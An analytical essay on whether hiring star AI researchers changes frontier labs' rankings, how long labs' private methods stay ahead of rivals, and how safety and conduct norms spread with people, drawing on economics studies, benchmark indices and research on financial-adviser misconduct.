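Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, started with about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists, roughly the top 0.2% in each of ten subfields. They then traced about 22,000 of these scientists' former doctoral students and postdocs in the United States, and recorded which companies hired them. They estimated:

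log Y = α log K + γ log L + δ log T + other terms

Y is the company's output minus the cost of what it buys in. K is its capital, L its number of employees, and T the number of these elite graduates it has hired so far. The other terms include research spending and fixed differences between companies, so the estimate depends on how each company's output changes as it hires more of these graduates.

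The estimates of δ ranged from 0.062 to 0.13. Baviskar and colleagues summarise the main result as an 8–13% productivity gain from doubling the number of elite graduates. The formula implies a slightly smaller gain of 6–9%, because doubling T multiplies output by 2^δ, which is about 1.06 if δ is 0.08 and 1.09 if it is 0.13.

Even that gain is hard to attribute to hiring alone. If a company with an output of $1 billion a year goes from one elite graduate to two, the formula implies that the second adds $60–90 million a year. More likely, companies hire such people while also buying computers, collecting data and reorganising, and much of the gain comes from the whole effort.

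Baviskar and colleagues found that future hiring did not predict present productivity, which counts against the idea that success leads companies to hire. But they acknowledge that better managers or other digital investments could explain the link, and do not make "definitive causal claims". Their causal evidence on patents is stronger. Five years after their first AI patent, companies' output was 25–30% higher than that of similar companies with no AI patents, and the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. This suggests that inventing with AI raises output, but not how much of the invention was due to the elite graduates.

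In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers who moved from about 16,000 American firms to 3,502 listed companies. They calculated each company's "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at its AI recruits' former employers. If half of a company's AI recruits came from a firm where 10% of staff worked on AI, and half from one where 2% did, its AI pool would be 6%.

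Companies with a larger pool of AI workers sold slightly more than companies with similar staff, capital and materials. The coefficient was about 0.005, so doubling the pool was associated with about 0.35% more sales. Wang and colleagues point out that AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. They estimate that the benefit per AI worker was two to three times as large as for other information technology workers.

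This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it may seem, because it compares different companies in the same industry. Well-run companies may both sell more and attract people from AI-heavy firms. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect who can move but should not otherwise affect sales. They found an effect in the same direction, and relied on this result only for its direction. But companies still choose which states to recruit from, so the problem remains.

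They also report that recruits were most valuable when they came from "flat" firms, meaning those with few layers of management. However, they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of layers, of which there could be at most 12. A company with 100,000 employees and ten layers scores 10,000, while a startup with 50 employees and five layers scores 10. The measure largely reflects size, so the result may mean that recruits from large companies were more valuable.

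The most recent study is Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They mapped moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, and scored each company with PageRank, a method originally developed for ranking web pages:

PR(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(j) × (share of j's departing AI workers who join i)

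N is the number of companies, and the sum covers every other company j. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. If a tenth of Google's departing AI workers join one firm, that firm receives 0.85 times a tenth of Google's score.

A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the following year, after accounting for the number of AI workers and other staff. Li and colleagues also matched 139 companies whose rank had jumped with companies that had been on a similar path. After the jump, the 139 companies were worth about 10% more than their matches, but their earnings did not clearly improve.

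Of the three studies, this one comes closest to a before-and-after test of hiring. But value rose without a clear rise in earnings, which may mean only that the hiring impressed investors. Li and colleagues accept that better business prospects could have attracted both the workers and the investors.

Their data also show that a lead in hiring is unstable. The top tenth of companies received 73% of all moves by AI workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010, but the companies in that group changed quickly. In the United States, about 27% of the companies with the highest scores dropped out of the top tenth each year, compared with 10% in the network for other workers.

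### Using an index to compare labs

No comparable study covers frontier labs, but one rough check is to compare how a lab's models ranked before and after well-known people joined or left.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. It changes the scale from time to time. Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), but only 43 on the scale used in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) three months later. The fairest measure is therefore how far each lab's best model was behind the leader on the same date:

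| Lab | April 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 0 | At least 3 | More than 5 |
| xAI | At least 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The July figures also draw on Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the September figures on Artificial Analysis (2026). The April scores for Meta's rivals come from the blog Virtual Uncle (2026).

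OpenAI's row shows why we shouldn't read too much into the others. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer in June and then went from one point behind to five, but hiring him didn't cause the drop. OpenAI's best model was the same in July and September, while Anthropic had released a better one. A lab's position can change by several points because of when labs release models.

### Meta's hiring drive

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips but a weak model. Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, scored only 18 on the April 2026 index, according to Virtual Uncle. Meta paid billions of dollars for a stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group, and offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to join. It also cut about 600 jobs in its AI division that October.

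A year after Llama 4, Muse Spark ranked fourth on the index. It was still weak at coding and at working as an agent, according to *Life After Llama*, but Meta improved it quickly. On a test that compares models in pairs on professional tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1,371 in July and version 1.2 scored 1,631 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 260-point gap means the newer model would win about four in five comparisons.

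Compute cannot explain all of this, since Meta already had a lot of it when it released Llama 4. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its software, model design and data over nine months, and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Some of that improvement came from methods available to everyone. If the field's methods become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimated, the remaining factor of about four came from Meta's own work.

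Much of that factor probably came from catching up. Mertens and colleagues found that Meta's earlier models used compute far less efficiently than those of other major developers, so people who had worked at rival labs would have known many ways to improve them. Meta was also starting over, so the newcomers had fewer established methods to displace. This is the best case for hiring stars. A lab with abundant chips and poor methods hired people who knew better ones, and it was competitive within a year.

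But Meta changed its leaders, staff, software and data all at once, so we can't tell what any one recruit added, or whether fifty good but less famous researchers would have done as well. Meta was also spending heavily, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States. Other labs caught up too. Six labs had a model above 50 on the index in mid-July, up from two in early June. One of them, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was six points ahead of Meta.

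Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, one of its best-paid researchers, decided to leave but stayed until Meta had launched its new Muse models in September (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Santosh Janardhan, who joined Meta in 2009 and runs its data centres and networks, announced in November that he would leave in early 2027 (财经网, 2026, *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职*).

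The departures have not visibly hurt Meta so far, but people who have since left worked on the models it released in September. The models it trains in 2027 will be a better test of whether those who stayed learned what the recruits knew.

### xAI without its founders

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of whom came from rivals such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The lab caught up quickly, and its Grok 4 model topped the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025. By spring 2026, most of the co-founders had left.

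xAI had slipped since Grok 4, but it did not collapse. Its best model was six points behind the leader in July 2026 and five behind in September, level with the best from OpenAI and Meta. If the founders' judgment had been irreplaceable, we might have expected a larger fall.

Compute is one reason xAI could catch up so fast and keep going. In 2024 it opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips, which it has since expanded. Few labs had anything comparable, so the founders might have achieved much less elsewhere. The regression by Mertens and colleagues suggests xAI also used those chips well, at least for models built before most of the founders left.

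xAI's history is consistent with founders mattering most at the start. They brought methods from other labs, hired a team and set up its training software, and by the time they left, others could continue the work. It is equally consistent with the founders still mattering a great deal, and with xAI losing its lead because they left. xAI also became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and no one knows how its models would have ranked if the founders had stayed.

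### Google, Shazeer and Jumper

Google was widely seen as trailing OpenAI when it brought Noam Shazeer back in 2024. Southern (2026) says in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. By April 2026, Google and OpenAI shared first place on the index.

That sequence fits the idea that one person can turn a lab around, but other explanations fit equally well. Google had its own AI chips, thousands of other researchers and an urgent commercial reason to catch up. It also rehired part of Shazeer's startup team, so even a clear gain would not be due to him alone. The more than $2 billion Google paid is evidence only of what it thought the hires were worth.

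After Shazeer and John Jumper left in June 2026, Google dropped out of the top three by mid-July and was more than five points behind in September. The departures came too late to explain this decline, because a frontier model takes months to develop and Google's July models largely reflected work done while Shazeer was still there. Google may have been falling behind already, and Shazeer may have left partly for that reason. By late autumn, Google's new Gemini 4 models were again among the strongest available, though Shazeer could have contributed to those too.

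Jumper's move is even harder to assess, because a general index barely measures work like AlphaFold. Anthropic ranked first a few weeks after the announcement, too soon for Jumper to have made a difference. If the move matters, the first signs will probably appear in Anthropic's scientific work.

Google has since changed so much that nobody will be able to isolate the effect of losing these two people. In August, Jeff Dean, who had worked there since 1999, left to start a company with several other top researchers, and Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. The Week's *Google* (2026) also cites a plan to spend $205 billion in 2026. Supporters of the compute view will attribute any success next year to the spending, while supporters of the star view will attribute any failure to the departures.

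### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with a group of well-known researchers. The lab had far less compute than the largest labs, which was the opposite of Meta's problem in 2025. None of the leading models on the index in July or September 2026 was from Thinking Machines.

The company had trouble keeping its founders. Tulloch left for Meta. Barret Zoph left in January 2026 over what Axios called "alleged misconduct", rejoined OpenAI, and by June was leaving OpenAI again. Luke Metz also left, and later joined Meta about two weeks before the news that Tulloch was leaving Meta. Lilian Weng resigned in the summer, saying that being a co-founder had strained her health. According to Axios, she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their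 successors.

Thinking Machines' record doesn't show that stars achieve little without chips. The company was less than two years old, and its first product was a tool for customising other developers' models, so topping the index was not its only aim. We also don't know whether the departures caused the company's struggles or resulted from them.

The exits do show that a lab can't count on its stars staying, even when they are founders with a large stake in its success. If the patent results apply, a lab that keeps a researcher for only a year benefits mostly from that person's work during the year and from what a few close collaborators learn. A large lab like OpenAI or Meta can accept such losses as part of competing, but a startup whose main asset is its founders can't.

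## How long a lab's private knowledge lasts

A researcher who joins a rival lab may bring methods that the rival would otherwise have taken months to find. Suppose Lab A discovers a better training method in January, and Lab B would have found it independently by July. If Lab B hires someone in March who can explain the method straight away, it has the method four months early. If the same person arrives in August, Lab B gains nothing from that method. A move that carries a secret therefore matters only during the secret's lead time, which is how long it would otherwise have stayed unknown to rivals.

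### How knowledge gets out

Rivals can learn what a lab knows in at least seven ways:

- They hire its researchers.
- They hear about it from its employees, who talk to friends at other labs and to strangers at conferences.
- They read its papers.
- They study its open-weight models, whose adjustable numbers anyone can download.
- They train their own models on the outputs of the lab's models.
- They steal code or documents, or benefit when somebody else does.
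- They make the same discovery independently.

Hiring a researcher speeds up a rival lab only if the researcher's knowledge would not have reached it sooner by another route, and word of mouth can be very fast. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research reports often getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another.

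Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on AI and security for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The experts worried most about leaks through people. Some of them said an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Former employees may not realise that what they know is a secret. The experts also thought an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could steal secrets by exploiting exposed passwords or a badly configured system.

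Other knowledge is harder to pass on. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to explain in conversation. Some methods are obvious to anyone who uses the model, as when the first reasoning models worked through problems at length, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A recruit probably adds most when the knowledge they bring is both complicated and invisible from outside, as much tacit knowledge is.

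Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, can help a lab catch up without hiring anyone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on many of a model's reasoning abilities. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get several times as much out of the same compute.

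However, the rival gets examples of good answers without learning how the original lab trained a model to give them. To go further, it still has to build its own system for training by trial and error. A recruit from the original lab could help with that.

### Discoveries made more than once

Even a lab that never leaks can lose its lead if somebody else has the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each discovered oxygen.

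The sociologist Robert Merton thought that the discoveries needing explanation were those made only once, not the simultaneous ones that most people treat as odd coincidences (*Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, 1961). *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer.

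The words "in principle" make this hard to test. If nobody repeats a discovery, Merton can reply that somebody would have made the discovery if the first person had not published. The hypothesis also leaves open how long the second discovery would take, which determines a lab's lead time. A lab whose rivals need ten years to repeat its discovery has a large advantage, even if the discovery was inevitable.

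Great scientists can be important even if others would soon have made the same discoveries. Someone who makes ten discoveries, each a year before anyone else would have, advances ten parts of the field by a year.

Two cases from AI give some idea of how long rivals take to catch up. One is compute-optimal scaling, which is about how to split a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. On 29 March 2022 DeepMind published a paper, usually known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, showing that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A lab that knew this could train a better model with the same compute.

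According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this before DeepMind published it. If so, a researcher who moved from DeepMind to either company just before publication would have brought little new information about it. But Shlegeris doesn't say when those people learned it, or whether they discovered it themselves or heard it from someone at DeepMind. The case fits Merton's hypothesis, but it could equally be a leak.

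The dates are clearer for reasoning models. OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, in January 2025 and described its training in a paper dated 22 January.

DeepSeek therefore caught up about four months after OpenAI's release but about 14 months after Q* existed. Someone who left OpenAI in December 2023 could have told a rival about the method more than a year before DeepSeek's paper, but a departure in December 2024 would have come only weeks before it. Other labs may have been developing reasoning models privately, in which case the real lead was shorter. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method.

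DeepSeek could see that o1 worked, so R1 was not an independent discovery in Merton's sense. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: once one lab shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it. Copying can also take less computation than inventing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, and its very rough guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵.

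Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. In both cases, rivals needed only months once they could see the result. A lab that delays a release may therefore keep its lead much longer, if its employees don't talk or leave.

### What an insider knows

In May 2026 Shlegeris tried to estimate how much outsiders miss, and judged that a job at a frontier lab, with all its private information, would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now everything Shlegeris would learn as an outsider over the next 2.5 months. The staff Shlegeris asked at AI companies gave a similar figure on average.

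This is an informed guess by Shlegeris, who is unsure of it and would like somebody to run a proper survey. Shlegeris also talks to lab researchers all the time, so someone without those contacts would learn more from a job at a lab, and would need to see further into the future to learn as much without one.

More importantly, the estimate concerns safety-relevant knowledge. Shlegeris thought the most valuable inside information was about how labs train models to behave well and prevent misuse, and the least valuable was about algorithms and model design. A rival trying to build a better model would have different priorities. For example, Shlegeris considers the exact mix of training data unimportant, but a competitor might pay a great deal for it.

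Labs also used to keep their models private for longer. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Competition has since pushed labs to release models sooner, and Shlegeris expects this to shrink insiders' advantage for a while. But if one lab pulls far ahead because its AI systems speed up its own research, it will have less reason to release them, and the gossip may stop. A month's head start would also matter more, because more would happen in a month.

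### Why RAND sees more at stake

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider leaks far more serious. They warn that stolen methods "could compress years of AI progress" for an adversary and wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. They also note that a method can be worth more than a finished model in some respects, because its holder can use it in every model they train afterwards.

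The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different recipients. A government or company that is years behind can gain years of progress if it gets enough of the leader's methods at once, but a rival only a few months behind cannot.

RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms roughly tripled the effective compute available for language models each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 2.5-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 26% more compute (3^(2.5/12) ≈ 1.26), and a two-year lead is equivalent to having nine times as much.

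An adversary that far behind might not be able to use what it learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. They did not try to measure the effect of any particular theft, and they think some secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Their experts assessed how attackers might steal methods and how labs could stop them, so the report is better evidence that secrets are hard to keep than that losing them would shorten a lab's lead by years.

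### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough check on how long a lab's lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

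How far open models lag depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

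Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two other open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

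Even a lab that restricts access to a model may not stay ahead for long. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, only to selected users such as defenders of critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Few outsiders could have learned much from Mythos Preview's outputs, though GLM's developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could have learned from the outputs of other models.

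All these figures measure how soon somebody matches a model's results, not how soon they learn its methods. Part of the gap is due to compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, so the Chinese labs might trail by months even if they knew everything Anthropic knows. On the other hand, distillation lets a lab match results without learning the methods. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gaps are therefore only a loose guide, but they suggest that leads of a few months are more typical than leads of years.

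A lab whose secrets each last only several months can keep a lead of that length indefinitely by continuing to find new ones. A researcher who leaves takes only what the lab knew by their last day.

### What one move is worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a rival gains by hiring someone who knows a lab's secrets:

gain = share of knowledge carried × (lead time − delay)

The lead time is how much of the old lab's lead remains when the person resigns, and the delay is how long it takes before the new lab can use what they know. If the delay is longer than the lead time, the new lab gains nothing from that knowledge.

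Suppose a researcher who knows half of a lab's private methods moves to another lab and needs two months to settle in. If those methods would otherwise have stayed private for another six months, the new lab gets them four months early. It gets the other half no sooner than it would have anyway. The average gain across all the methods is ½ × (6 − 2), or two months.

If the old lab can require six months of garden leave, during which it pays the researcher but bars them from working for a rival, the delay becomes eight months. By then the secrets are known outside the old lab, and the new lab gains nothing.

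These numbers are only illustrative, and the result changes a lot with the lead time:

| Case | Share carried | Lead time (months) | Delay (months) | Gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | ½ | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| With six months' garden leave | ½ | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Short lead time | ½ | 3 | 2 | ½ |
| Long lead time | ½ | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Long lead time with garden leave | ½ | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Researcher knows less | ¼ | 6 | 2 | 1 |

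The long lead time is roughly the 14 months between Q* and R1. If a researcher had taken half of that knowledge to a rival at the start, the rival would have gained six months. Even six months of garden leave would have removed only half of that gain. If a secret will last three months, the rival gains only half a month, and garden leave removes all of it.

A lab can also limit how much of its private knowledge any one person has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets among teams. For example, if someone who prepares training data needs to know how it affects a training method, the team working on the method can send a summary instead of the full recipe. But researchers who can't see each other's work will probably have fewer good ideas, and the strictest versions of this approach would fundamentally change how a lab operates.

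The formula leaves out the time it takes to train a model with the new method, which Epoch AI puts at perhaps three months. The new lab would need that time however it learned the method, so the omission doesn't change how much time a recruit saves. A recruit may save more time than the formula suggests if they also know which versions of the method failed, since someone who had only heard about the method would have to find that out by experiment.

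The result is very different if the recruit brings lasting judgment instead of a secret. Suppose a star's research taste makes the new lab's progress 5% faster for as long as they work there. After a two-month delay, the new lab gains 0.05 months for every month that passes:

gain = 0.05 × (months since resigning − delay)

After one year the gain is half a month. After four years it is 2.3 months, provided the star stays and keeps choosing well. Six months of garden leave would reduce the four-year gain to 2.0 months, a loss of about nine days of progress for the new lab. In the starting case, the same leave removed the whole benefit of the hire.

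A lab can keep using a secret after a rival learns it, but it loses a star researcher's judgment when that researcher leaves.

A recruit usually brings some of both, and the patent evidence on hiring suggests that firms keep relying on recruits after the information they brought is out of date. But a recruit who leaves after a year has had little time to contribute more than secrets.

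## How norms of conduct travel with people

A researcher who changes labs brings knowledge and habits, such as how many tests they run before trusting a result, or when they warn a manager that something looks dangerous. If enough colleagues adopt them, those habits become the new lab's norms. But people disagree about whether an organisation's norms come mainly from its employees or from the incentives, competition and law it faces.

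The best argument that individuals shape norms is that outside pressures leave a lot of room for choice. Rules rarely specify how much care is enough, and firms with the same competitors and regulator often behave very differently. Somebody has to decide what counts as a worrying result, and colleagues may follow that decision until it becomes standard practice.

The best argument that pressures shape conduct more than individuals do is that the pressures remain after any particular person leaves. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) points out that the way financial advisers are paid encourages misconduct. An adviser who gets a commission on every trade has a reason to trade too often with a client's money, whoever the adviser is. Similarly, if a lab delays a model for three months of extra testing and loses customers to a rival, its investors may replace whoever insisted on the delay.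 On this view, careful firms employ careful people because caution is profitable, and would soon find similar people if those employees left.

### Four ways to change a norm

One person can change an organisation's norms in several ways, and what happens after they leave depends on which they used:

| What the person does | What we would expect after they leave |
|---|---|
| Sets rules as a founder or manager | The norm lasts until a successor changes the rules |
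| Teaches colleagues | The norm lasts while those colleagues stay, and may follow them to new employers |
| Attracts like-minded recruits | The norm fades as those recruits leave and others join for different reasons |
| Threatens to leave | The norm weakens at once, unless someone else can make the same threat |

If pressures such as law and competition produce a norm, a researcher's departure should change nothing, but a new law or a new competitor should change behaviour even if all the staff stay. It can be hard to tell whether a person or the pressures produced the norm when that person changed the pressures, for example by persuading a government to pass a safety law. The norm then no longer depends on that person, although it might not have existed without them.

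### Misconduct among financial advisers

After regulators expelled the American brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The newcomers may have taught their colleagues to do so, but dishonest advisers may also have looked for employers that tolerated fraud.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses mergers between advisory firms to separate these explanations. Suppose two firms merge, each with branches in Atlanta and Boston. The first firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, the second firm's Atlanta advisers share an office with the offenders, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues with clean records. If the second firm's Atlanta advisers then commit more misconduct than its Boston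 advisers, firm-wide pay and policies can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both groups. Selection is also unlikely to explain it, since the advisers didn't choose their new colleagues and the decision to merge covered whole firms.

In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) counted a customer complaint as misconduct if the adviser paid at least $10,000 to settle it or lost in arbitration. They measured the newcomers' misconduct before the merger and everyone else's afterwards, so the newcomers' future colleagues could not have influenced their records.

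Financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. In a working paper covering 483 mergers, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) found that only 1.65% of advisers with a clean record committed fraud in the three years after a merger. At that rate, a 37% increase means about six more offenders per 1,000 advisers. Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its effect on colleagues.

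The working paper also tested other explanations. When the team randomly reassigned advisers to branches in 5,000 simulations, none produced an effect even half as large as the real one. The result barely changed when they left out supervisors, so a few lax supervisors can't explain it. Advisers at the acquiring firm responded about as strongly as those at the acquired firm. This counts against the idea that people were adapting to a badly run branch, because the acquired firm's advisers usually moved into the acquirer's offices.

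But the team found no significant evidence that honest colleagues made advisers more honest, McQuater reports in *Viral actions*. William Gerken's explanation is that most advisers already behave well, so seeing another do so teaches them little, whereas seeing someone misbehave makes them reconsider the risks and rewards. If safety norms work like this, sending a few careful researchers to a careless lab would achieve little unless they also had the authority to set rules. But good testing habits may spread more easily than honesty, because testing an AI model is a technical skill that people can teach openly, while fraud is secret.

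Dimmock and colleagues found strong evidence that people transmit norms, but their study doesn't show that people matter more than incentives. They compared branches of the same firm to remove the effect of the firm's incentives, so they didn't measure that effect.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, came closer to a direct comparison by following branch supervisors who changed employers, as economists have done with inventors. Differences between supervisors explained 2.3 times as much of the variation in branch misconduct as differences between firms. When they accounted for year-to-year changes in each firm's policies, supervisors and firms explained about the same amount.

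Supervisors seem to influence misconduct partly by deciding whom to employ. They explained over six times as much of the variation in the hiring and departure of people with a record of misconduct as firms did. Their training may also matter. In 2010 one of the industry's qualifying exams cut its coverage of rules and ethics, and branches whose supervisors had passed the older version had less misconduct.

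Still, as with the inventors, comparing firms can't measure the effect of anything the firms share, such as American law or the widespread use of commissions. If Congress had banned commissions, misconduct might have fallen everywhere, even with the same supervisors.

Norms may also spread between firms without anyone changing jobs. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2018) found that companies were more likely to commit financial misconduct when neighbouring companies did, apparently because of peer influence rather than weak local enforcement.

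### What founders leave behind

Founders can set rules and choose the first staff, so their influence should last longer than an ordinary colleague's. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, tested this on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. In 1994 and 1995 their team asked a founder of each firm how they had originally meant to organise it, and asked the current chief executive the same about the present. They classified the answers by:

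- **Attachment:** whether people would stay for love of the company, interesting work or money.
- **Selection:** whether the firm hired for skills, long-term potential or cultural fit.
- **Control:** whether the firm relied on peers, professional standards, formal procedures or direct oversight to coordinate work.

Of the firms still run by a founder, 57% had kept the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23% of those run by another chief executive. Founders' models therefore often changed after the founder gave up control.

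Changing the model drove people out. The study's simplest equation was:

√(annual turnover, in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

A firm that changed none of the model's three dimensions would lose about 7% of its staff a year (2.594²), and one that changed all three would lose about 21% (4.574²). Baron and colleagues put the increase at only 3.9 percentage points because they squared the difference between the square roots instead of subtracting one turnover rate from the other. Firms that had changed more also had fewer employees with at least five years' service, which suggests that long-serving employees were leaving. A new chief executive made no clear difference to turnover once the team accounted for changes to the model.

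A follow-up, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), tracked the firms until 2001. Changing the founder's model tripled the risk of failure. Bringing in an outside chief executive did not noticeably affect that risk, but it slowed the growth of firms' market value. When a founder stepped down as chief executive, the firm suffered no detectable harm unless its model changed too.

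These results suggest that a founder's choices can still affect a firm after someone else takes over. Employees join because they like how the firm works, and a later manager who changes it loses some of them. But struggling firms may be more likely to change their model, so some of the firms that changed might have failed anyway. Only 28 of the 154 firms in the analysis failed, and the founders were recalling their intentions years later.

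The study also concerned how firms treat their employees, not how they treat the public. A lab's promise to test its models thoroughly might last for the same reason, if many of its researchers joined because of that promise. But it might be less likely to last if breaking it would bring in billions of dollars, some of which would go to those researchers through their shares.

### Leaving to start a rival

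People who lose an argument at work sometimes start their own company. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) examines such firms in the car, semiconductor and laser industries. Ransom Olds, for example, clashed with the investor who controlled Olds Motor Works over whether to build larger cars and whether to improve manufacturing to reduce defects. Olds lost, had to leave in 1904, and founded a rival, Reo.

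In Silicon Valley, 12 of the 13 leading semiconductor spin-offs up to 1986 followed a disagreement about strategy or a conflict with management. In several industries, spin-offs were also more common just after a firm changed owners or hired an outside chief executive. This fits the finding that changing a start-up's model drives out its long-serving staff.

In Klepper and Thompson's model, each manager has a view of the best strategy, and the firm follows a weighted average of those views. A manager leaves to start a firm when:

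(θ − x)² ≥ k

Here θ is the strategy the manager thinks best, x is what the firm does, and k is the cost of starting a new firm. The further x is from θ, the more the manager thinks the firm is losing by its mistake.

To apply this to safety, suppose a leader with 20% of the influence at a lab wants ten weeks of testing before each release, and the other leaders want five. The lab compromises on six weeks (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5). That is four weeks less than the leader wants, so the leader leaves if k is 16 or less. If that happens, the old lab tests for five weeks and the leader's new lab tests for ten.

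The threat to leave can also change the old lab's behaviour. If k is 9, the lab could keep the leader by testing for slightly more than seven weeks. Klepper and Thompson did not include such bargaining, but it follows naturally from their condition. When investors are eager to fund new labs, k is low and the threat is more powerful. But the lab may refuse, and it then loses the person who was arguing hardest for caution.

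Whether the split makes the industry more careful depends partly on how well the new firm does. Klepper and Thompson found that spin-offs generally outperformed other new firms, so dissenters who leave may gain a good deal of influence. Some spin-offs also preserve old practices. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that people have often founded firms to continue with ideas their employers were abandoning.

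These disputes were about technology and management rather than ethics, and some of the accounts came from founders, who may prefer to say they left on principle rather than for money. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted to do things differently, is the best-known spin-off of this kind in frontier AI. Spin-offs are a useful test of the two views because they soon face much the same market as their parents. The firms should remain different if people determine norms, and become more alike if competition does.

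### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

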